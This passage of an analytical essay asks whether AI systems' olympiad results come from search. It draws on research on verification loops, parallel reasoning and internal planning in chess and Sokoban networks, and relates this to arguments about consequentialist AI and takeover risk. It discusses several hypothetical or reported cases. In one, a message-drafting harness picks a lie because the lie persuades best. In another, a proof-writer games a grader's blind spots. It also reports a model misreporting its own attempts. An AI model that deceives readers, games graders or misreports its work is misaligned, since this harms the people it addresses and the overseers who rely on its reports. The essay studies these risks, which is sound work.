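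Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for IMO 2026, which would be good evidence that parallel selection is unnecessary if each model had made a single attempt per problem. Whether they did is not established, and it can't be inferred from the score, because a model that usually fails could also score 42 points by selecting well among many attempts. Suppose, for simplicity, that the six problems are equally hard for the model. To have an even chance of solving all six with one attempt each, it must be right about 89% of the time. With 64 independent attempts per problem and a perfect selector, it needs to be right in only 3.4% of attempts, or about one in 29.

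## Where the search takes place: the surrounding program, the written reasoning or the network

Even if we knew that a high olympiad score came from selecting well among many attempts, we wouldn't know which part of the system did the selecting. A program outside the model can generate and compare candidates by calling the model repeatedly. The model can also do this within one written chain of thought, by trying an approach, finding a fault and trying another. Or the network can compare candidates in its numerical computation, before any text appears. Researchers have found some evidence for each, though nearly all of it comes from systems other than Deep Think.

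### A loop around an ordinary model

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried the same olympiad problems with publicly available models and a program that made them check their own work:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The model reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a prompt that tells it to act as a grader, checks every step and writes a bug report.
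4. Optionally, the model goes through the report and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution in the light of the report, and the program goes back to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

The bug report classifies each problem as a critical error, such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, or a gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.

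Part of the program's contribution is separate from selection: Step 2 gives the model a second allotment of reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 of these in one call, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft without finishing the problem.

The five checks guard against careless grading. If the grader misses a certain error 30% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the error gets past all five checks about once in 400 attempts (0.3^5). But a grader that wrongly faults a correct proof 10% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. The mistakes also may not be independent, since the model that grades the proof also wrote it and could miss the same error every time.

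Huang and Yang report that the program solved five of the six problems, all but Problem 6, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. In MathArena's best-of-32 test, the same models had earned 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points. Huang and Yang add a detail missing from MathArena's general description, which is that the model picked one of its own 32 solutions for people to mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% is therefore a success rate after self-selection rather than coverage.

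An ordinary Gemini model, without Deep Think's special training, thus seems to have solved as many problems as the gold-medal system once a program made it check and revise its work. The comparison is uncertain, partly because the olympiad's coordinators did not mark these proofs. Huang and Yang also say only that they ran the procedure "some number of times" per problem, so the program may have used far more computation than 32 drafts would. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 relied on hints to use induction and analytic geometry, although they later solved both without hints, using more computation.

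MathArena provided better evidence by running Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 mathematics competition for university students, held after the code was released. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the code, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd.

This program searches, under the convention that any procedure with alternatives, scoring and a decision counts as search. The alternatives are successive versions of a proof and separate runs, and the grader's verdict determines which one the program accepts. In some cases the program also steers the search, because it prompts the model to submit partial results if it can't finish, and the report on an unfinished proof then shapes the next version. The program cannot return to an earlier version. It contains no mathematical knowledge, and every judgement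 it acts on comes from the model.

### One model on two harnesses

Very small decisions about the harness can change how much of a result we credit to the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens long conversations so that Astra can continue from them.

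| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The news site TNW highlighted this comparison in an article headlined *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

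The headline is only partly right. The harness explains the gap between the two columns, since the model is the same in both. But the adapter only gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and doesn't solve any games. The same kind of change also did much less for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's scores tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and shortened its conversations. TNW gives Sol's score on the Standard harness as 7.8%, and three times that is under 25%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same games, but it suggests that Astra itself accounts for a good part of the 99.9%.

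ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its provider designed for it. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness draws several candidates and picks one. The 37-point gap between the best scores therefore isn't evidence of search in the surrounding program, although better memory could well help a model that searches in its own reasoning.

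In another experiment, on a different harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols move, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The boundary is harder to draw here because a running solver holds its candidates in the memory of an ordinary program outside the network, as in any tree search, but the model decided that a search was needed and wrote the solver. The version of Deep Think that Google released in August 2025 can also run code, so it could in principle do the same.

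### Backtracking in one chain of thought

A model can also search without a surrounding program. For the baker's rolls, a single chain of thought might read: "4 + 6 = 10. But each tray holds 6 rolls, so adding is wrong. Go back and multiply: 4 × 6 = 24." The text contains two candidates for the first step and a verdict on one of them, and that verdict changes what the model writes next. The model also returns to an earlier point. The passage therefore appears to pass all five tests for search.

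Backtracking in written reasoning is less reliable than in a tree search, though. AlphaProof can reload any stored proof state exactly. A language model has to restate the earlier point and may get it wrong, and the failed attempt remains in its text, where it can influence what comes later.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, documented how search in written reasoning goes wrong. They gave models tasks with a known structure and required each step in a fixed format, so that a program could compare the reasoning with a correct procedure. Some models returned to the wrong earlier state, which made them repeat or miss whole branches. In the game of making 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out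 of tokens.

Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if every move obeys the rules of the problem, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary steps. To show why this matters, they imagine a search through a tree of two-way choices with depth d, in which m of the endpoints are solutions. At each choice the model considers both branches with probability q and otherwise overlooks one. The probability that it finds a solution is

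1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 99% of the time at depth 10 but only 38% at depth 30. A test of shallow problems would therefore give little warning of failure on deeper ones.

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the number grew, and the smaller models got worse sooner. The researchers conclude that reasoning models wander instead of exploring systematically.

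These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones explore. The task is also unusually demanding, because leaving out one branch makes the answer incomplete, whereas an olympiad contestant needs only one proof and can overlook the others. A model can also wander and still be searching. Independent random samples aren't systematic by this definition either, and a depth-first search that runs out of time before it reaches a solution would fail it too. Lu and colleagues have shown that the written search of these models was unreliable, but not that the models didn't search.

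Written reasoning is also a less trustworthy record than the log kept by the surrounding program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in the game of 24 but listed only a few when it had to summarise its attempts. If a model can misreport the working it has just written, that working may also be an incomplete account of how it reached its answer.

### A model that opens its own branches

A model can also start parallel paths within its written reasoning. *Parallel-R1* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to use separate markers for a parallel block, each path within it and the summary. The model can open several such blocks in one solution.

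Qwen had to learn the format before it could learn to use it well. The researchers prompted a stronger model for examples, and it produced validly formatted ones for 83.7% of easy school problems but for none of about 18,000 harder ones. So they first trained Qwen on roughly 7,000 easy examples. They then applied reinforcement learning on the same easy problems, rewarding only solutions that were correct and contained a parallel block. Finally, they trained it on harder problems with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct.

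The resulting model averaged 48.9% over four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.1% for a model that had only ordinary reinforcement learning on the harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 19.2% and the other model scored 14.8%. Yet the better model opened parallel paths in only 27.3% of its solutions.

The reward strongly affected how often the model branched. In a second version of the system, the model used parallel blocks in 13.6% of solutions when training rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding the blocks directly raised that to 80.3%, but accuracy fell on most of the tests. Alternating between the two rewards gave 63.0% and recovered most of the lost accuracy. A model can evidently learn to branch because training rewards it, even if branching doesn't make its answers more accurate.

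During training, the model also changed where it tended to open the blocks, from near the beginning of a solution to nearer the end. The researchers infer that it first used parallel paths to look for an answer, then learned to find an answer by a single route and use the paths to check it. They base this on the position of the blocks and two worked examples, so it is plausible but not well established. If they are right, the same markers in a log could indicate a search in one solution and a check in another.

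In another experiment, the researchers encouraged parallel paths for the first 200 steps of training and then rewarded only accuracy. The model used the paths less and less, while its accuracy on the AIME continued to rise and peaked at 25.6%. Practice with parallel paths seems to have improved the model even after it had mostly stopped using them. The evidence is weak, since the AIME has few questions and 25.6% is the highest score measured during training.

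It isn't clear that Parallel-R1 searches. The paths are alternatives, but nothing scores them, and the summary may pick one, merge several or merely restate them. In the first version, the paths may not be independent, because information can leak from one to another. Only the second version masks the paths from one another, as parallel sampling requires, and it did slightly worse on average (47.1% at best). Parallel-R1 cites Deep Think as an example of what it tries to reproduce, but relies on Google's public announcement rather than inside knowledge of how Deep Think works.

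### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network might also consider later steps without writing anything. Chess is convenient for studying this because every future move ends on a particular square. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The study removed the tree search and tested the network alone. The network takes a position, passes it through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move.

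The study selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't, each with a single winning line. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The question is whether the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows.

To find out, Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching:

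1. Run the network on the puzzle and record its internal values.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that affects which move is best, and run the network again.
3. Copy the internal values for one square from the second run into the first.
4. Measure how much less probable the correct move becomes.

Changing the network's middle-layer activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role lowered them by only 0.55 on average. If the network ignored future moves, such as the rook's move to h4, changing the third move's square should have had little effect.

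Jenner and colleagues found two more signs of look-ahead. A component in one of the later layers carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single value in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such values in the network, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier they trained on the network's internal values also predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

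This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current move. It isn't yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues looked at one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two good lines to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the network weighed the two against each other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' turns. He acknowledges that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching very sophisticated patterns.

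Even if the network plans, the plan may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layor chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and the future moves still affected the probability of the right answer. But most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favored safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to counter that tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. So an internal procedure can find the right answer and still fail the decision test, because another part of the network overrides it.

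### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

Some of the most detailed evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how the game works. To count as planning under the paper's definition, the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

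For every square, Bush and colleagues could read from the network a prediction of whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions form a route, which the researchers could watch develop. The agent extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one example, it first planned a direct route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once.

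*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar Sokoban network plans. Some internal values represent "a box on this square will go left", others represent the other directions, and the network's connections extend a path of these moves one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path grow instead. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. The network therefore has something like steering and return, even though no program stores a list of branches.

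The evidence for language models is more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal values already represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had evidently prepared at least two possible endings and then written towards one of them. This is internal look-ahead, but choosing a rhyme a few words in advance is much simpler than planning a proof.

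### Chess "without search"

Disagreement about where search takes place can lead researchers to rename a paper. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that played strong chess without a tree search, and called their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They later renamed it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The network had learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. "Amortized" means that the engine did the heavy computation in advance, during training, and the network learned to approximate the results in one pass.

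Both titles can be defended because they describe different parts of the process. No search program ran while the network played, but one had produced its training data. Whether the network itself searches is a separate question. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela's network is also trained on search results, learning to reproduce the preferences of a tree search guided by an earlier network.

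The same could be true of a language model. If Google trained Deep Think on the outcomes of long explorations, a single chain of thought might now produce a proof that used to take many. We couldn't tell from the finished proof whether this had happened.

### Four ways to draw the line

To determine whether the model or the program does the searching, we can ask which one controls branching, which one scores the candidates, where the candidates are stored, and what would be left if we removed the procedure.

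| System | Who decides to branch | Who scores | Where the candidates are | What is left without the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | The program, guided by the network's suggestions | The network estimates progress, and Lean checks each step | A tree in the program's memory | A network that can suggest single steps |
| Huang and Yang's loop | The program | The model, in its bug reports | The program's records | The whole model, writing single drafts |
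| Parallel-R1 | The model, by writing a marker | Nothing explicitly; the model writes a summary | Text that the software keeps in separate threads | The whole model, writing one chain |
| Backtracking in one chain | The model | The model, in writing | The chain of thought | A model that answers with less working |
| Leela's network alone | The network, if it branches at all | The network | Its internal values | A damaged network |

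The criteria agree only for Leela's network, where everything happens inside the network and we can't remove the look-ahead without altering it. Huang and Yang's loop is part of the program under three of the criteria and part of the model under the scoring criterion.

We don't know whether the model or a surrounding program starts Deep Think's parallel paths. Google describes parallel thinking "during response generation", which would fit a model that opens its own paths, as Parallel-R1 does. Its account of the programming contest, in which several agents each propose a solution, sounds more like a program that starts a fixed number of runs. Google also trained the model to use extended reasoning paths, so even if a program opens them, the model has probably learned something about how to branch or what to do with the branches.

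The scoring is more likely to take place in the model. Google's technical report describes Gemini as criticising its own hypotheses, and the olympiad system reportedly had no external tools that could check a proof. A separately trained version of Gemini could still do some of the scoring, in which case that part would take place in a network, but not the one that wrote the proofs.

The candidates themselves are almost certainly outside the network. In all four designs that fit Google's statements, the software that runs the model has to store the text of every line of reasoning so that the model can continue it. Google can therefore inspect the candidates easily, but this storage isn't evidence that the software does anything else with them.

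Running the model behind Deep Think with a single chain of thought would show the effect of removing the parallel procedure, but Google's model card doesn't include such a score. If the model did nearly as well on one chain, the procedure would look like an add-on. However, the Parallel-R1 experiment suggests that a model trained with parallel paths may keep the benefit when it no longer uses them. The test would therefore measure how much the procedure adds when the model answers a question, but not what it contributed during training.

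### The product or the network

The main argument for treating the whole product as the unit is consistency. AlphaProof's tree was in a program outside its network, so if we say that AlphaProof searched, we are counting the network, the tree and Lean as one system. We then have to count everything that Google ran in 2025 as one system too. Otherwise we would be comparing a complete system from 2024 with one component from 2025, and the component would seem to search less.

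The marks also measure the performance of the whole product. As ARC Prize's two scores show, a model has no single level of ability independent of its harness, and even the simplest harness involves decisions about what the model may remember.

On the other hand, a network keeps whatever it has learned when the program around it changes. Huang and Yang's program worked with three companies' models, and each of those models could be used in another program. A search in the surrounding program is also easy to find, limit or switch off because somebody wrote it, whereas a network's search would be learned. The researchers who studied Leela needed a great deal of work to establish even a small part of what that network does. This is why Hubinger and colleagues put the word "internally" in their definition of an optimizer.

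The network itself only computes probabilities for the next token, and software runs it in a loop to produce text. If we count that loop as a separate program, then a network and a program jointly produce even an ordinary chain of thought, and a model that backtracks in writing is using a harness to search. But most people who say that "the model" solved a problem mean the network together with this simple loop, and a network that learned to reason in writing learned to do so with the loop in place. It seems reasonable to count the loop as part of the model, as long as we say so.

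The choice of unit should therefore depend on what we want to know. If we ask whether a system won a gold medal without search, the unit has to be the whole system, and the answer depends on whether anything in Deep Think scored its lines of reasoning and used the scores to choose among them. Google's description of hypotheses and criticism makes that likely but doesn't prove it. If we ask whether Gemini has learned to search internally, the medal is almost no evidence, because a network that searches and one that merely writes good first drafts could have produced the same five proofs. Only experiments like those on Leela and the Sokoban agents could tell them apart.

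## What the answer implies for claims about consequentialist planning

Some people claim that very capable thinking must plan by predicted outcomes. An olympiad medal won without search would refute this only if the claim covers olympiad mathematics and allows no exceptions. The claim's best-known defenders have stated it more carefully, and they were surprisingly unconcerned about theorem proving.

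### The claim in its authors' words

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2021 he spent several hours discussing those dangers online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic. In the published transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky describes consequentialism as a search for an input whose result scores high. In symbols, the system looks for an x that makes

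S(R(x))

large, where R gives the result of x and S scores that result. For a cat, x is a series of muscle movements, R(x) is where the cat and the mouse end up, and S is high if the cat has the mouse.

Ngo suggested that an AI might follow something like a rule of obedience instead. Yudkowsky replied that the world is complicated, so a book of rules that worked as well as searching for the right action would have to be unmanageably long. He also argued that hard tasks contain many subproblems, and that training is likely to find one set of patterns that works on all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. (He asks readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument.)

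Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". By "want" they mean that the AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

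Yudkowsky and Soares explain the advantage of planning in another page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, by comparing two drivers. One has memorised a list of turns, and the other has learned a street map and can plot a route between any two points. The driver with the map copes much better with new journeys. They think evolution gradually favoured planning for the same reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. All forty times the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares find the second wasp more purposeful, but concede that she may only have been following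 slightly less rigid rules.

All of this describes a tendency, not a necessity. When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as holding that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about the first such systems that present methods are likely to produce. A single system that did without planning would therefore be one piece of evidence against the claim, but would not refute it.

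### Theorem provers and chess programs

Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it did not, and gave the example of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers that is very hard to prove. He thought a "shallow mind" might prove it by memorising a vast number of fairly simple proof patterns, learned through self-play, and then searching deeply with them. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

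More generally, he expected that AI systems which learned to do almost any useful task at a sufficiently superhuman level would be able to generalise to taking over the world. He thought this would probably happen more slowly, and at higher levels of ability, with theorem proving. Science worried him more because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments. Choosing an experiment means looking for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between two hypotheses, which is already planning actions by their effects.

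But Yudkowsky thought theorem proving needed direction. "Human math is very much about goals", he told Ngo, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said that a mathematician built more like GPT-3, a language model of the time, would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search". The olympiad result tests this remark more directly than any other part of the 2021 discussion.

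In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat chess programs in a similar way. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* says that we can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will beat us. It steers the chessboard to a win. *The Road to Wanting* also warns against confusing a program's aims with its makers' aims. IBM's engineers hoped that beating Garry Kasparov would bring them scientific fame, but Deep Blue, which searched chess moves and steered the board, did not share that aim. So Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that a system can search very powerfully without having aims outside a narrow domain.

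### The argument from the medal

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo starts from the observation that AIs have solved several "grand challenges", chess among them, with far less generality than people had expected to be necessary. One can extend this reasoning to the olympiad:

1. Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.
2. It did so without explicit search.
3. A system that doesn't search explicitly doesn't plan over outcomes.
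4. Reaching that standard takes high capability of the kind that the claim is about.
5. Therefore, high capability of that kind does not require planning over outcomes.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is secure, but the second is unproven, and it is false in the wide sense of "search" if Deep Think scores several finished proofs and returns the best one.

The third premise does not hold in general. Leela's chess network and the Sokoban agents act on future moves that they represent internally, even though no external program lists options for them.

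It is harder to tell whether the olympiad requires the relevant kind of capability. A researcher from OpenAI's olympiad team pointed out to Scientific American that contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem. The post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes the claim about much longer work, such as new large-scale engineering projects. Unforeseen obstacles keep arising in such projects, whereas an olympiad problem doesn't change while the contestant works on it.

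Yudkowsky made the exception for mathematics in 2021, four years before the medal, so he did not invent it to save the claim. A critic might still suspect the claim's defenders of changing their criteria after the fact, since whenever a system without obvious goals does something hard, they could reply that it wasn't hard in the right way. Ngo's observation about past grand challenges gives some support to this suspicion.

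### Three questions in place of one

The argument from the medal treats "search" and "planning over outcomes" as if they were the same property. Three separate questions show where they come apart:

1. Does the system select among candidates?
2. What are the candidates: texts, or actions in the world?
3. By what standard does it select: validity, or predicted effect?

A scorer that checks validity computes some V(x) from the candidate x alone, while one that judges by effect must compute R(x), the predicted outcome of x, before it can apply S. Only the second kind fits Yudkowsky's description of consequentialism.

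A chess engine selects among moves by their predicted effect on the game. AlphaProof also selects, choosing Lean commands partly by the predicted number of further commands the proof will need. That is also a predicted effect, but on the state of a proof. So if a system selects by predicted effect, one also has to ask what the effect is on.

If Deep Think chooses among finished proofs, it is selecting among texts, presumably by whether the proof is correct. A planner that chose among proofs by whether publishing them would raise Google's share price would also be selecting among texts, but by a very different standard.

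### Four drafts of one request

To isolate the difference, suppose someone asks a language model to write a message asking a colleague to work a Saturday shift. A harness samples four drafts, has the model score each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The drafts and scores are invented.

| Draft | Grammar, out of 10 | Predicted chance that she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Would you be willing to work my shift on Saturday?" | 10 | 35% |
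| B. "Could you work my Saturday shift? Ill do both your Sundays." | 8 | 60% |
| C. "can you do saturday, id realy appreciate it" | 3 | 45% |
| D. "The manager say its your turn to work Saturday." (This is a lie.) | 6 | 80% |

The harness returns draft A if the scoring prompt specifies grammatical correctness, and draft D if it specifies how likely the colleague is to agree.

The two versions share the same model, the same four texts and the same code that picks the highest number. Both generate alternatives, score them and choose one, and neither can steer an unfinished draft or return to one, so anyone who classifies procedures by their structure has to give both the same label. They are also equally strong, in that neither can make any message more than four times as likely as in a single attempt.

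Changing the selection criterion changes what the selection is good at. If the predictions are right, a draft picked at random would have a 55% chance of success. Choosing by predicted agreement raises this to 80%, while choosing by grammar lowers it to 35%. The drop is accidental, because in a different set of drafts a persuasive message could have had perfect grammar.

The choice now also depends on the reader. Suppose the colleague has just discussed the rota with the manager and would recognise the lie. The predicted chance for draft D might fall to 5%, and the harness would return draft B. The grammar version would still return draft A, because nothing about the colleague affects its scores. One can therefore test which standard a system uses, even without access to its scoring prompt, by changing a fact about the world and seeing whether the choice changes.

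This resembles the definition of wanting in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, where an AI wants a particular outcome if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. In the post's example, nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

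The message loop falls far short of that. It can get around an obstacle only if one of its four drafts happens to, and it stops once it has returned a message. It doesn't try again if the colleague refuses, or prevent anyone from changing the scoring prompt back to grammar. Still, its choice of message is consequentialist by Yudkowsky's definition, and that choice is already dishonest.

### Proofs chosen because they convince

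Validity and predicted effect are easy to tell apart in the message example, but harder to tell apart for proofs written in prose. Lean checks a formal proof mechanically, whereas a reader has to judge a prose proof, and a model that grades proofs can be fooled.

Suppose a grader tends to miss gaps in very long proofs. A system that chose proofs by the mark it expected them to get would learn to favour long ones, and would sometimes return a long proof with a gap over a short one with no gap. As with draft D, the system would have chosen that proof for its effect on a reader.

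Ngo raised this case in 2021, asking why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs. Yudkowsky answered that a system which selects plans because people will approve them is still looking for inputs that lead to a certain outcome, their approval. By the same reasoning, a system that writes proofs to please a marker is consequentialist in a small way, even though it deals only with mathematics.

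The standard Deep Think learned depends on what its training rewarded, which Google has not disclosed. If the reward came from a check that is hard to fool, the system is most naturally described as selecting for validity. If it came from a model's score of the proof, the system may have learned to select for whatever that model scores highly. The two standards usually agree, since the easiest way to get a high score from a good grader is to be right. One could tell them apart by showing Deep Think different graders with known weaknesses and seeing whether its proofs changed to suit them.

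### Choosing steps for where they lead

Someone defending the claim could reply that even an honest mathematician plans by outcomes all the time. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example, Euclid supposes that a finite list contains every prime, multiplies them all together and adds one. This is pointless unless one sees where it leads. The new number leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list.

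In the earlier notation, x is a line of the proof, R(x) is what that line makes it possible to prove, and S is high if this brings the proof closer to the theorem. AlphaProof calculates something like this explicitly, and a model that writes good proofs in prose must at least behave as though it did. On this view, the olympiad result is an example of consequentialist thinking, which is the opposite of what the argument from the medal concludes.

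I think this reply is correct about mathematics, but it isn't enough to defend the claim. The outcomes in Euclid's proof are mathematical facts, so preferring a line of reasoning that leads to a theorem is not a preference about what happens in the world.

Yudkowsky answered that the ability may carry over even if the preference doesn't. He compared it to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A system trained only on red cars could also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. If proving theorems and planning in the world draw on the same patterns of thought, a system trained hard on one may be close to being able to do the other.

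It is unclear how far this applies to Deep Think. It runs on a general-purpose language model that can also write programs and plan a holiday, but its maker trained it on those tasks too, so these abilities don't show that skill at proofs produced skill at planning.

### Planning that leaves no trace of a search

A system could also have absorbed the results of planning in training, as the chess networks that learned from search engines did. Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat that fails to catch a mouse. Small parts of its brain may be adjusted as a result, and later the cat just uses the adjusted parts. Someone examining those parts would find what looks like a pattern lookup and no search, but the lookups all point towards catching the mouse because catching mice shaped them. He conceded that this makes it harder to find the consequentialist parts of a cat by looking for searches.

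The same could happen with the four messages. If someone repeatedly trained the model on the drafts with the highest predicted agreement, it might eventually write something like draft D on the first attempt. There would be no harness or scorer, and the log would contain one prompt and one answer.

Such a model might have learned a habit or learned to plan, and the changed fact would help to tell which. If the prompt mentions that the colleague has just spoken to the manager, a model with a habit will tell the lie anyway. A model that writes draft B instead, without ever having trained on such a case, is probably predicting how she will react. The same test separates the wasp that inspected her burrow forty times from the one that stopped, and it has the same weakness in both cases, because a sufficiently detailed habit can look like planning.

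Other writers think it matters little what produced a plan if the plan is effective enough. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* opens with a builder who has read the arguments about AI safety and has limited the system to avoid the dangers they describe. The system is "just a GPT", a model that predicts text, though with better intuition than any human. As the title suggests, Veedrac thinks the danger comes from how strongly the outputs are optimised, and that agents are only one way for this optimisation to do harm.

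Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an imaginary time machine that has no mind or desires and outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If the most effective output is a design for machines that kill the programmers, the time machine will print that design. In the message example, any method that reliably finds the most persuasive text will find the lie whenever the lie is most persuasive, whether the method is a tree search, four samples or a single trained guess.

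But he also says that a plan's danger depends on how hard it was to find. His example of a harmless planner is a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. The plan is ambitious, but it took no work to find and doesn't help Ngo save the world.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* claims that agency is independent of optimisation power. A critic commenting on it calls this clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The critic has a point, because time machines don't exist and it is difficult to see how a real system could keep finding very effective plans in new situations without some way of working out their effects. We therefore still need to ask what mechanism a real system uses to find its plans.

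Veedrac's argument is still a good reply to anyone reassured by the absence of a visible search, but it has less force when the output is a proof. The best possible proof of a theorem is a correct, complete and perhaps elegant piece of mathematics. Apart from the possibility of deceiving the reader, optimising a proof has little potential for harm, far less than optimising a plan for acquiring money or power.

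### Why skill at proofs need not bring aims

On the other side, the best reason to think the olympiad result is harmless is that a preference for valid proofs is not a preference about the world. The score V(x) is the same whether or not there is a war, so it cannot rank peace against war. Selecting more strongly for validity only produces better proofs.

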